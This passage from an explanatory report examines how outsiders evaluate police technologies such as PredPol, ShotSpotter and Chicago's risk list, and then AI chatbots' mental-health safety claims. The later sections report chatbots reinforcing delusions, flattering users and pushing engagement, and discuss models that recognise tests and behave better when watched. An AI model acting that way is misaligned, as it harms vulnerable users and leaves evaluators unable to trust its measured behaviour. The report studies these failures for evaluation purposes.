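Researchers can count the people a system misses only if they know who is walking past. Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge academics to run a test in which 188 actors walked past police vans with working cameras in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (2026) reports that the system correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, though it very rarely gave a false match. If Sussex's system also identified about half, its 61 correct alerts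 would mean that about 60 other wanted people had walked past unnoticed.

The Cambridge team also found that the system was better at identifying Black men than any other group, and Essex paused its use. In a second study, the National Physical Laboratory found a similar pattern but did not consider it statistically significant, according to Essex Police (2026). The two results may not conflict, because a real difference can fall short of statistical significance when there are too few volunteers or the system runs at a different sensitivity setting. Researchers could test gunshot detectors in a similar way by firing live rounds and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places.

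### How outsiders obtain police records

Public-records requests are the most dependable method because anyone can repeat them. They produced Plainfield's crime reports and patrol data, and a sales presentation that Geolitica prepared for a California police department. But a request can only produce records that a department keeps. When the Wilson Center at Duke University evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, the data did not show whether officers had confirmed gunfire, so the center could not compare the accuracy of ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls.

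Exposed data can reveal what no police department would release, as Geolitica's server did, but researchers cannot plan a study around a security mistake. Access to that server was later closed, so reporters could not have gotten newer forecasts from it. City auditors are in the best position because they can question officials and match internal files. New York's auditors joined two databases by hand to calculate the hours spent on unconfirmed alerts.

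Trade-secret clauses can block all of these routes except the leak. American public-records laws generally exempt trade secrets, and a contract may label a product's outputs or error logs as confidential. The contract may also require the police to warn the company about a request, giving it time to object. If the company stores the records on its servers, a department can reply that it does not hold them. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their source code, but a list of old forecasts or a count of false alarms would help a competitor very little. New York's comptroller found nothing inherently confidential in the yearly ShotSpotter figures that the auditors wanted the police to publish.

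Privacy protections can also limit outside checks. ShotSpotter does not tell even New York's police exactly where its sensors are, so the auditors could not fully check their placement. After a privacy review by New York University's Policing Project, the company said it had adopted advice to refuse requests and subpoenas for audio. This protects people whose conversations the microphones might catch, but it also keeps outsiders from listening to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, which would be the most direct way to check them. An independent expert could listen to the sample in confidence.

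On 2 December 2026, Phoenix's city council voted to spend up to $6.1 million on five more years of FireFLY, a rival gunshot detector that uses machine learning. A police commander told Buchanan (2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*) that response times in the targeted areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 and that crime was down, but conceded that too many things had changed to credit the detector. Buchanan had asked the police for their recent evaluations of FireFLY but had not received them when the council voted.

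## Trials and city comparisons of police software

The police commander in Phoenix could not say what the gunshot detector had achieved because too much else had changed at the same time. Some researchers have avoided this problem by assigning software at random, or by comparing places with and without it. Because they measure crimes or shootings rather than the accuracy of forecasts or alerts, their studies test the harm-reduction claim more directly than other outside evidence does. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether software prevents crime, because officers may ignore a good forecast, and even a poor one might prevent crime by getting them out of the station.

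### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles

The best-known trial tested the method behind PredPol, the company later renamed Geolitica. Mohler, Short and colleagues ran it in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, and reported it in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). For each shift, a crime analyst and an algorithm separately marked 20 boxes, each 150 metres square, as likely sites of burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. A random number generator then chose which map officers would receive for the next 24 hours. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that they differed. Officers patrolled with the algorithm's map on 249 days and an analyst's on 261.

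The researchers randomised days, not neighbourhoods, so the same officers faced the same local problems under both conditions. They also counted crime across each whole division, so the figures would still include a burglary committed one street away to avoid a patrol.

The algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

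Here μ is the box's usual rate, which depends on its crimes over the past year. Each crime at an earlier time tᵢ adds risk that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off.

In one division, the researchers scored each map only on days when officers were using the other one, so that patrols to a map's boxes would not distort its score. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of crimes and the analyst's 2.1 per cent, while random boxes would have contained 1 per cent. The algorithm also beat simple maps of the previous three or seven days' crimes, but the trial did not include a simple map of the previous year, the period the algorithm learned from. In that division, 62 per cent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place a month later, so a yearly map might have done nearly as well. However, Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests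 on historical data in which models of this kind beat long-term maps.

### What the 7.4 per cent refers to

The trial is usually remembered for a 7.4 per cent fall in crime. The US Justice Department's website CrimeSolutions describes this as the gap between patrols using the algorithm's maps and patrols using the analysts'. It is actually an estimate of how much less crime there was at average patrol levels than there would have been with no patrols in the boxes at all. Mohler and colleagues fitted this line separately for each kind of map:

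crimes that day = the division's usual level + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

When patrols used the algorithm's maps, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime (β = −0.00098), a statistically significant result. The coefficient for the analysts' maps was −0.00047 and was not significant.

The random draw determined which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes, which they patrolled when they had spare time. On a day with many crimes, they would have had more calls to answer and less spare time, so high crime and low patrol time would go together even if patrols deterred nobody. Since this would affect days with either map, the difference between the two lines is better evidence than either line alone.

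That difference is small compared with its uncertainty. The slopes differ by 0.00051, with a standard error of 0.00067, which gives a z value of about 0.8. Mohler and colleagues did not report this test. Only the algorithm's slope differs significantly from zero, but that does not mean the algorithm's and analysts' slopes differ significantly from each other.

A simpler approach is to compare total crime on the two kinds of day. The paper does not make this comparison, but its tables contain the totals. The Southwest division had 981 crimes on 117 algorithm days and 986 on 117 analyst days. Across all three divisions, crime was about 1 per cent lower on algorithm days, with a 95 per cent interval from a 7 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise. The estimate is rough because it treats crimes as independent and the totals may omit some shifts.

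The two slopes imply an advantage of about 4 per cent, which is within the interval, so the algorithm's maps may have prevented more crime than the analysts' maps did. If a patrol deters burglars for more than a day, the true advantage would be larger than it looks, because analyst days would benefit from the previous day's patrols. But the trial gives much better evidence that the algorithm predicted crime than that it reduced crime.

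### Who ran the trial

George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, two of the seven authors, co-founded PredPol. Three others sat on its board of advisers, and the remaining two worked for police forces that took part in the research. The acknowledgements disclose the links to the company.

Researchers with a financial interest in the software cannot bias a random number generator, and officers cannot favour a map if they do not know which one they have. But the researchers can still choose which result to emphasise. Here the abstract gives the 7.4 per cent, and the paper projects savings of $17.3 million a year across Los Angeles, both compared with no patrols. A police chief choosing between software and an analyst needs to know how those two compare with each other. Readers can work this out because the researchers published their totals, which is a good reason to insist on such totals in any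 trial run by people with a stake in the product.

### A small trial in Shreveport

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested crime forecasts that their own staff had developed. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Six districts took part, matched in pairs with similar crime levels. In three districts, chosen at random, officers received maps marking the blocks with at least a 40 per cent chance of a property crime in the next month. Officers in the other three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations, so the trial compared forecasts with usual practice rather than with no patrols.

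Over seven months, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where officers had forecasts and by about 24 where they did not, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so it could easily be due to chance.

The Shreveport trial was unlikely to produce a clear result. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and researchers normally aim for at least 80 per cent. RAND put the power of the trial's tests at 10 to 30 per cent, and calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30 per cent for the power to reach 80 per cent. If the forecasts had reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, the trial would have detected the reduction only about one time in ten. Shreveport had only six randomised districts, while Los Angeles had 510 randomised days. The lack of a significant effect in Shreveport therefore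 doesn't contradict the Los Angeles result, whether or not that result is reliable.

The police also departed from the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the marked blocks, but they never met. In two of the districts, officers stopped people for minor offences, checked their records and asked about local burglaries. In the third, they concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 after that, because of illness, leave and a shortage of volunteers.

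During the first four months, crime in the first two districts fell by 35 per cent compared with their matched controls. RAND warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the evaluators had run many tests and gaps of that size between the two groups had appeared in earlier years, before any district had forecasts. The fall also continued in September and October, after the extra hours had been cut by more than half.

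The forecasts may have added little to what officers already knew. The marked blocks barely changed from month to month, and some officers who looked at new maps said they already knew the trouble spots. They valued the extra time for talking to residents more than the maps. A better trial would give both groups the same tactics and hours, so that only the maps differed.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

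Chicago's police used software to forecast which people, not places, would be involved in gun violence. In March 2013 they sent district commanders a list of 426 people with a high estimated risk of being murdered. The model, built at the Illinois Institute of Technology, counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who was later murdered, or with an associate of that person.

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, had to construct a comparison group. They began with 17,754 people who had at least one such link to a murder victim but were not on the list. Some had scores as high as people on it, because each district had its own cut-off and officials had removed some names. The researchers gave each person the weight

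w = p / (1 − p),

where p is the estimated chance that someone with the same age, record and risk score would be listed. A person with an even chance gets a weight of 1, and a person with a 2 per cent chance gets about 0.02. The weighted group resembled the list closely, although its risk scores were still somewhat lower, and the researchers adjusted for that separately.

The table compares the two groups over the following year. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

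| Outcome | Likelihood for people on the list, relative to the comparison group | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.37–1.75 |
| Murdered | 1.04 | 0.28–3.85 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64–3.89 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2–6.7 |

The list had no detectable protective effect. The intervals are so wide that it could have prevented or caused many shootings of the people on it. Only three of the 426 were murdered, so a perfect programme could have saved only three more lives.

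The higher arrest rate for shootings is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes, and if these were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 7 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, the list may have helped police to solve crimes, since Chicago's police said they looked through it for suspects after a shooting. They might also have arrested innocent people because those people were on the list. Police attention might also have provoked more violence, but Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence of that.

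The researchers also checked the city's monthly murder count, which fell by about four when police began using the list. When they repeated the analysis with false start dates, they found a similar or larger fall for every month back to October 2012. Murders were already declining, so they could not attribute the fall to the list.

As in Shreveport, few people acted on the forecasts in any consistent way. Commanders received almost no guidance, and in more than two thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the programme's failure more on poor implementation than on the idea of predictive policing, according to Fortune (2016). The evaluation also covers only the first version of the model. Its developers say a later version was much better, with 29 per cent of the 400 highest-ranked people involved in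 gun violence within 18 months. But even with a more accurate list, officers would still need something useful to do with it.

### Shootings with and without ShotSpotter

To study ShotSpotter's effect on shootings, Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016. They found no significant reduction in gun homicides or arrests, according to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. They did not know which parts of each county had sensors, because that information was not public. If sensors covered a tenth of a county's shootings and prevented a fifth of those, the county's total would fall by only 2 per cent, which is easy to miss.

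Researchers could study ShotSpotter more closely in Chicago because the city installed it in eleven phases, so some police districts had sensors before others. Coverage grew from about three square miles in 2012 to 137 by May 2018. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared each district that received sensors with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of districts that did not yet have them. The researchers chose the weights to match the district's earlier crime trend, then applied difference-in-differences.

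| Outcome | Estimated difference per covered district | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal shootings | +0.9 | −0.7 to +2.5 |
| Non-fatal shootings | +2.6 | −2.3 to +7.6 |
| Other assaults and robberies with guns | +0.7 | −6.8 to +8.1 |
| Calls reporting gunfire | +21 | −90 to +132 |
| Guns recovered | +12.3 | +5.5 to +19.2 |

Only the increase in guns recovered is statistically significant. If the estimates are monthly, like the counts the researchers analysed, the interval for non-fatal shootings makes a fall of more than about 10 per cent unlikely, but a fall of a fifth would still be possible for fatal shootings, which averaged about 2.6 a month per district. The percentages that Connealy and colleagues print beside their estimates cannot all be right, although they suggest greater precision, because they imply that a district has more fatal shootings than non-fatal ones.

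This uncertainty matters for SoundThinking's claim that ShotSpotter saves lives by getting help to victims faster. The covered area had about 440 fatal shootings a year, and the system cost between $8.8 million and $12.3 million. Preventing 1 per cent of those deaths would save about four lives a year, at a cost of $2 million to $3 million each. Many people would consider that worth paying, but a study of one city could not detect such a small effect. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking through the ShotSpotter debate* also allows that the benefit may be real but very small and hard to measure.

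Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City*, studied Chicago and Kansas City, Missouri, with federal funding. In Kansas City, residents made 22 per cent fewer calls about gunfire in the covered area than in a weighted set of similar streets. This could mean that there were fewer gunshots, or that people stopped calling because they expected the sensors to report gunfire. The second explanation fits the figures for victims better, since the researchers found no change in shootings, or in assaults and robberies with guns. Officers did collect more bullets and casings, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. But Piza reports in *The impact of gunshot detection technology on gun violence* that police did not solve a larger share of gun crimes in either city.

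Mohler, who worked on these studies, also co-founded PredPol. A researcher with an interest in selling police technology can evidently still publish unfavourable results, at least about another company's product.

Some evaluations are much more favourable. Connealy and colleagues cite evaluations that found a 46 per cent reduction in serious assaults with guns in Cincinnati and a 24 per cent reduction in violent gun crime in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. SoundThinking (2023) publishes on its website a study of St. Louis County, Missouri, in which reported assaults fell by about 30 per cent in areas with ShotSpotter compared with the rest of the same precinct. New York University's Policing Project, which carried out that study, receives funding from ShotSpotter, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*.

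The choice of area may be a bigger problem than the funding. The county's police installed the sensors where crime had been persistently high. Places chosen because of a bad period tend to improve afterwards even without intervention, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A control area with the same earlier trend reduces this problem, and the studies of Chicago and Kansas City used one.

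The results from Cincinnati and Winston-Salem are too large to dismiss, and ShotSpotter may work better in some cities than in others. But most evaluations that count victims, including those with the most carefully matched controls, find no reduction in shootings. There is better evidence that the system helps police reach the scene quickly and find guns and casings.

### Harms that crime figures leave out

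A study that counts only burglaries or shootings can miss other harm that the software causes, such as a slower police response to a call about a violent partner. Topper examined urgent 911 calls in Chicago between 2016 and 2022, as ShotSpotter spread across the city. Officers took almost two minutes longer to arrive, a 13 per cent increase, because they were also answering ShotSpotter alerts. Their chance of making an arrest on those calls fell by about 9 per cent. The delays were longest when few officers were on duty.

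Needless stops are another harm. Over seven months, officers in Shreveport filled in 786 cards recording interviews with people in the three forecast districts. The trial's main outcome was property crime, so stopping an innocent person did not count against the programme. Some officers thought the operations had improved relations with residents, but a survey of the people they stopped would have been better evidence. In Chicago, people on the police list were 39 per cent more likely than the comparison group to have some contact with the police in the following year, but were not measurably safer. The list later grew to almost 400,000 people, about 290,000 of whom had scores high enough to bring extra scrutiny, according to Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*. The police abandoned the list in 2020.

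These burdens fall unevenly. In the part of Chicago where ShotSpotter began, 90 per cent of residents were not white, compared with 51 per cent in the whole city. The police could reply that they put sensors where the shootings were, and that the victims lived there too. The evidence on whether alerts lead to more stops is mixed. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited frequent alerts as a reason for stopping people, but the National Institute of Justice reports that Piza's research found no more police enforcement after ShotSpotter alerts than after 911 calls. That comparison is per alert, so the total number of stops can still rise if the system produces many more alerts than there were calls.

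### What public crime data made possible

None of the ShotSpotter studies needed the company's source code. Crime and death records existed whether or not a city bought the software, and in Chicago the researchers knew which districts had sensors and when they got them. Outsiders have no comparable record of where and when Project Maven was used, which is one reason the Somali figures are so hard to interpret.

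Public data support only the simpler analyses. Anyone can repeat the study of Chicago's monthly murder count, but the comparison of individuals relied on confidential police files covering more than 870,000 people with arrest records. The Better Government Association's *ShotSpotter, before and after* uses FBI data to show murders in cities that stopped using ShotSpotter, but it does not compare them with similar cities that kept it.

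Outsiders also struggle to explain a result. If shootings do not fall, the cause could be false alerts, officers who arrive too late, or gunmen who are not deterred by a faster police response. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but researchers would need the company's recordings and the police dispatch logs to tell them apart.

Outsiders also cannot decide which places get the software first, though controlling that order would provide stronger evidence than statistical adjustment. If Chicago randomly chose the order in which districts received ShotSpotter's replacement and published the dates, anyone could use the city's public crime data to estimate the effect on shootings, even if the software stayed secret.

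## Testing AI companies' claims on their public models

AI companies publish nothing like a city's crime data. Only the company can see how its chatbot answers people in distress, and those conversations are too private to release. But anyone can open an account and talk to the chatbot, which is not possible with an army's targeting software. In a black-box test, researchers send messages and judge the replies without seeing the system's workings or logs. Several outside groups have tested ChatGPT this way, and their results can be compared with OpenAI's claim that it made the chatbot safer for people in a mental-health crisis.

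### How OpenAI measured the improvement

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model behind ChatGPT. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that replies falling short of the company's standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less frequent. The claim covers conversations about psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships with other people.

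OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often replies fell short in real conversations before and after the update. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. The company also ran the models on sets of difficult test conversations and had another AI model grade the replies.

| Reduction in undesired replies | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 |
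|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 90% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 95% |

The last column follows from the models' scores. On the test for psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 0.273 to 0.926, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The share of bad replies therefore fell from 0.727 to 0.074, and

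(0.727 − 0.074) / 0.727 = 90%.

The clinicians' figures are lower partly because they use a different model as the baseline. A reduction from GPT-4o, which GPT-5 replaced, measures a different change than a reduction from August's GPT-5.

Disagreement among the clinicians could also have made the reductions they measured look smaller. Two clinicians agreed on a reply only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Suppose that 40 per cent of an old model's replies and 10 per cent of a new model's are really undesirable, a reduction of 75 per cent. If each clinician misjudges 15 per cent of replies at random, two clinicians will agree about 75 per cent of the time. They will mark 43 per cent of the old replies and 22 per cent of the new ones as undesirable, so the reduction will appear to be 49 per cent.

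### What stayed private

OpenAI published the 65 and 80 per cent reductions without the starting rates, which determine how many people benefited. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* puts the number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide at about 1.2 million a week, or 0.15 per cent of 800 million users. A 65 per cent reduction would spare 78,000 of them a week if one in ten used to get an undesired reply, but only 780 if one in a thousand did.

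The company also withheld the error rates of the system that finds relevant conversations. Suppose that 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,080 messages, 93 per cent of them false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote and warned that small differences in method could change its numbers significantly.

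The 65 per cent fall for self-harm may not measure the new model's effect alone. OpenAI observed the fall as it introduced both the model and "additional safeguards". Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. Users benefited whichever changes caused the fall.

### Hard test sets and the company's own standard

OpenAI built its automated tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A test that every model passes cannot show improvement, but choosing cases this way also exaggerates it. Suppose an old model fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and a new model fails in 100 different ones. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 100 per cent, although users are no safer. OpenAI states that error rates on these tests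 do not represent ordinary traffic.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that 8 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in conversations about suicide were undesired in late 2025. Combined with the paper's estimate of 243 million weekly American users of AI chatbots, that would mean about 29,000 people a week received such replies. The 8 per cent rests on what the paper calls simplifying assumptions and on percentages that OpenAI had published for "challenging" conversations. Most conversations are easier than those, so the true number could be far lower.

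OpenAI also wrote the definition of a good reply. It used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted. The company did ask outside clinicians to check its definitions, and there is no neutral standard it could have used instead. But a different definition can change which model scores better. In conversations about mental health, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of ChatGPT's main model, above GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (8.95 against 8.03 out of 10). GPT-5-mini scored lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.79), especially in a scenario about panic attacks (7.64 against 9.68).

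None of these measures counts harm to people. OpenAI does not report what happened to users after the conversation, and it may have no way to know. A user may be unharmed by a clumsy reply or attempt suicide after an ideal one. Fewer bad replies probably lead to less harm, but nobody has measured how much less.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test

While OpenAI was preparing its announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test with the opposite result. The group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and to GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52.

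The centre almost certainly tested the August version of GPT-5, because its report was out by 14 October, when MLex published *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), 11 days after the update. It is less clear whether the researchers used the public app or the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, and the two can behave differently. MLex describes GPT-5 as "integrated into ChatGPT", which may mean the app, while Quinn writes only that researchers sent prompts to each model.

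The gap between the models is small enough to be luck. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, the pooled rate is 115/240, or 48 per cent, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points and

z = (63 − 52) / 120 / 0.065 = 1.4.

That formula may be too cautious, because both models apparently received the same prompts. z then depends on how many prompts produced a harmful answer from only one model, which can be counted from the paired answers but not from the totals. If there were 61 of these prompts, split 36 to 25, z would still be 1.4. If there were only 25, split 18 to 7, z would be 2.2, and the centre would have reasonable evidence that GPT-5 was worse.

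GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The centre took this as evidence of a design that puts engagement before safety. That could be right, but an offer to keep talking can also help someone in distress, depending on what the chatbot offers to talk about.

OpenAI's claim about October could be true even if GPT-5 was worse in August, and the two findings together would help explain the clinicians' lower figures. If August's GPT-5 gave about a fifth more bad replies than GPT-4o, as the centre's totals suggest, a 65 per cent cut from that level would be only a 58 per cent cut from GPT-4o's level.

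When a British study criticised ChatGPT in November, OpenAI pointed to its recent changes. According to eWeek, it cited its figure of 65 to 80 per cent, its consultation of more than 170 mental-health professionals, and its practice of moving high-risk conversations to safer models. If the centre tested the August version, its results could not reflect the October update. But to accept OpenAI's answer, readers must accept the company's private figure as a rebuttal of public evidence.

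### Tests made after the update

The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) describes a British study which reported that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and failed to flag risky behaviour. These examples show that failures still happened, which OpenAI had not denied. To test a claim that failures had become less frequent, researchers need to run the same conversations on an older version as well.

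Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They took 14 opening messages from an earlier project, SpiralBench, and had another AI model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. Some of the messages were about conspiracies, and others suggested psychosis or mania. Research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. The team also ran the same scenarios through the API, for 56 conversations in all.

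In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much severity-weighted harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning of the conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when the simulated user had usually become more deluded.

Kirgis and colleagues got their most useful result on OpenAI's claim by repeating 14 scenarios through the API in early October 2025. The SpiralBench project had run the same scenarios through the API in mid-August and found about ten times more harmful than helpful behaviour from GPT-5. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor, although the model's name had not changed. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a warning that a test can be out of date within weeks. It is also what one would expect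 if the 3 October update worked. The evidence is limited because there were only 14 conversations per date and an OpenAI model graded them.

The improvement was not steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that the faster model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than October's GPT-5 on the difficult tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Its mental-health replies seemed slightly better in trials with real users, but OpenAI had little confidence in that result because bad replies are rare and the trials were small.

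### What companies and outsiders report in 2026

OpenAI now publishes mental-health scores, including unflattering ones, with its major ChatGPT releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's answers over a long conversation. In the self-harm tests, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent for the June model to 90.1 per cent for August's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies when it tried the new model with real users.

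The results may differ because the simulated users represent a type of conversation that rarely occurs, or because the live trial was too small to detect the change. OpenAI also ran the simulated conversations without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, which may have stopped some of the bad replies there. The company said it would investigate. An outsider who saw only one of the two results would have wrongly predicted the other.

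The scores are also hard to track over time, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test sets and advises against comparing scores across reports. Each product also needs its own scores. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its new voice model did better than the old one on self-harm (0.96 compared with 0.89) but worse on emotional reliance (0.82 compared with 0.88).

An open test avoids part of this problem, since anyone can run it on any model. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included it among the tests for the October models. But developers can train on an open test, deliberately or not, and a model may then do better on the test than with real users.

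The largest independent test is by Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated graders checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or assisted suicide.

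This is good evidence of improvement across the industry, and it comes from a group that did not write the companies' definitions. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the older models were no longer available in the apps and Transluce could test them only through the API. Kirgis and colleagues had found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the app, so Transluce's figures may overstate how harmful the older models were for app users, and therefore how much the models have improved.

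Newer models still fail in less obvious ways. They will help with a farewell note or a story about suicide even when the details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a single reply increasingly contains both advice to seek support and the harmful material the user asked for. The Center for Countering Digital Hate noticed the same pattern a year earlier. Whether such a reply passes a test would depend on whether the grader looks for a hotline number or for harmful content.

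Other tests in 2026 concentrated on what the models still get wrong:

- In about 35 per cent of conversations in a test by the data company Scale AI, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a crisis but did not refer the user to help, reports Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*. The title is wrong, because the figure is a share of conversations and not of chatbots. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, likewise describes research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer people.
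- Psychologists who held long conversations with chatbots for the company Mpathic found that almost all the models struggled with subtle signs of risk. AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, notes Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).
- Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found failures in five areas and called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

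These results are compatible with Transluce's, because a chatbot can be much safer than its predecessor and still leave a third of people in crisis without a referral. OpenAI claimed a reduction, so evidence of current failures does not refute its claim. However, a parent deciding whether to let a child use the product may care more about those failures than about the reduction.

### What a black-box test cannot see

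Outside testers choose which conversations to test, and only the company knows how common each kind is in real use. Testers therefore cannot calculate the overall rate of bad replies, even if they measure the rate for every kind of conversation. Suppose a chatbot replies badly in 0.1 per cent of conversations about ordinary sadness and 20 per cent of those with a deluded user. If deluded users account for 5 per cent of the conversations, the overall rate is 1.1 per cent. If they account for 1 per cent, it is 0.3 per cent. To help with this problem, OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns from users' chats, and Transluce has published a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

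Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. If researchers hold n conversations and see no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand conversations without a failure is consistent with a rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,600 of the 1.2 million people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week.

The app also does things that are hard to reproduce from outside. ChatGPT can use what it remembers from earlier conversations, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this could reinforce delusions, but they could not test it. They also could not find a way to run large-scale tests of the router that moves sensitive conversations to other models. In Canada, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, obtained harmful content in 62 per cent of attempts through OpenAI's API and 38 per cent in the ChatGPT app. They could not attribute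 the difference to the app's safeguards, because the app had mostly answered with a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, and sometimes with a stronger one. Transluce, which had special access from three companies, found that the apps added banners offering resources but that models were otherwise not generally safer there.

Some safeguards act on a user's account rather than the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that if the company's systems detect a user planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, contact the police. A tester who poses as such a user sees only the chatbot's answer, so the test would miss the protection the review provides and any harm it causes when reviewers misunderstand someone.

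### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Simulated users can give the test away by being too articulate or by describing a crisis as neatly as a textbook case. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital. GPT-5 responded as if this were real, but a model more likely to detect tests might not.

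If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the test will underestimate harm. Suppose two versions both give bad replies in 10 per cent of real conversations. The older one never recognises a test, so it fails 10 per cent of the time there as well. The newer one recognises 70 per cent of test conversations and fails in only 2 per cent of those. Its measured failure rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

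If a model behaved better only in conversations that looked like tests, researchers would report a 56 per cent reduction although real users were no better off. This is a reason to take OpenAI's figure seriously even though the data is secret, since it comes from real conversations. Outsiders can reduce the problem by making simulated users more realistic, as Transluce did with the companies' help, or by checking whether models behave differently in conversations that look less like tests. They cannot replay real conversations unless users or the company provide them.

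### Legal risks for researchers

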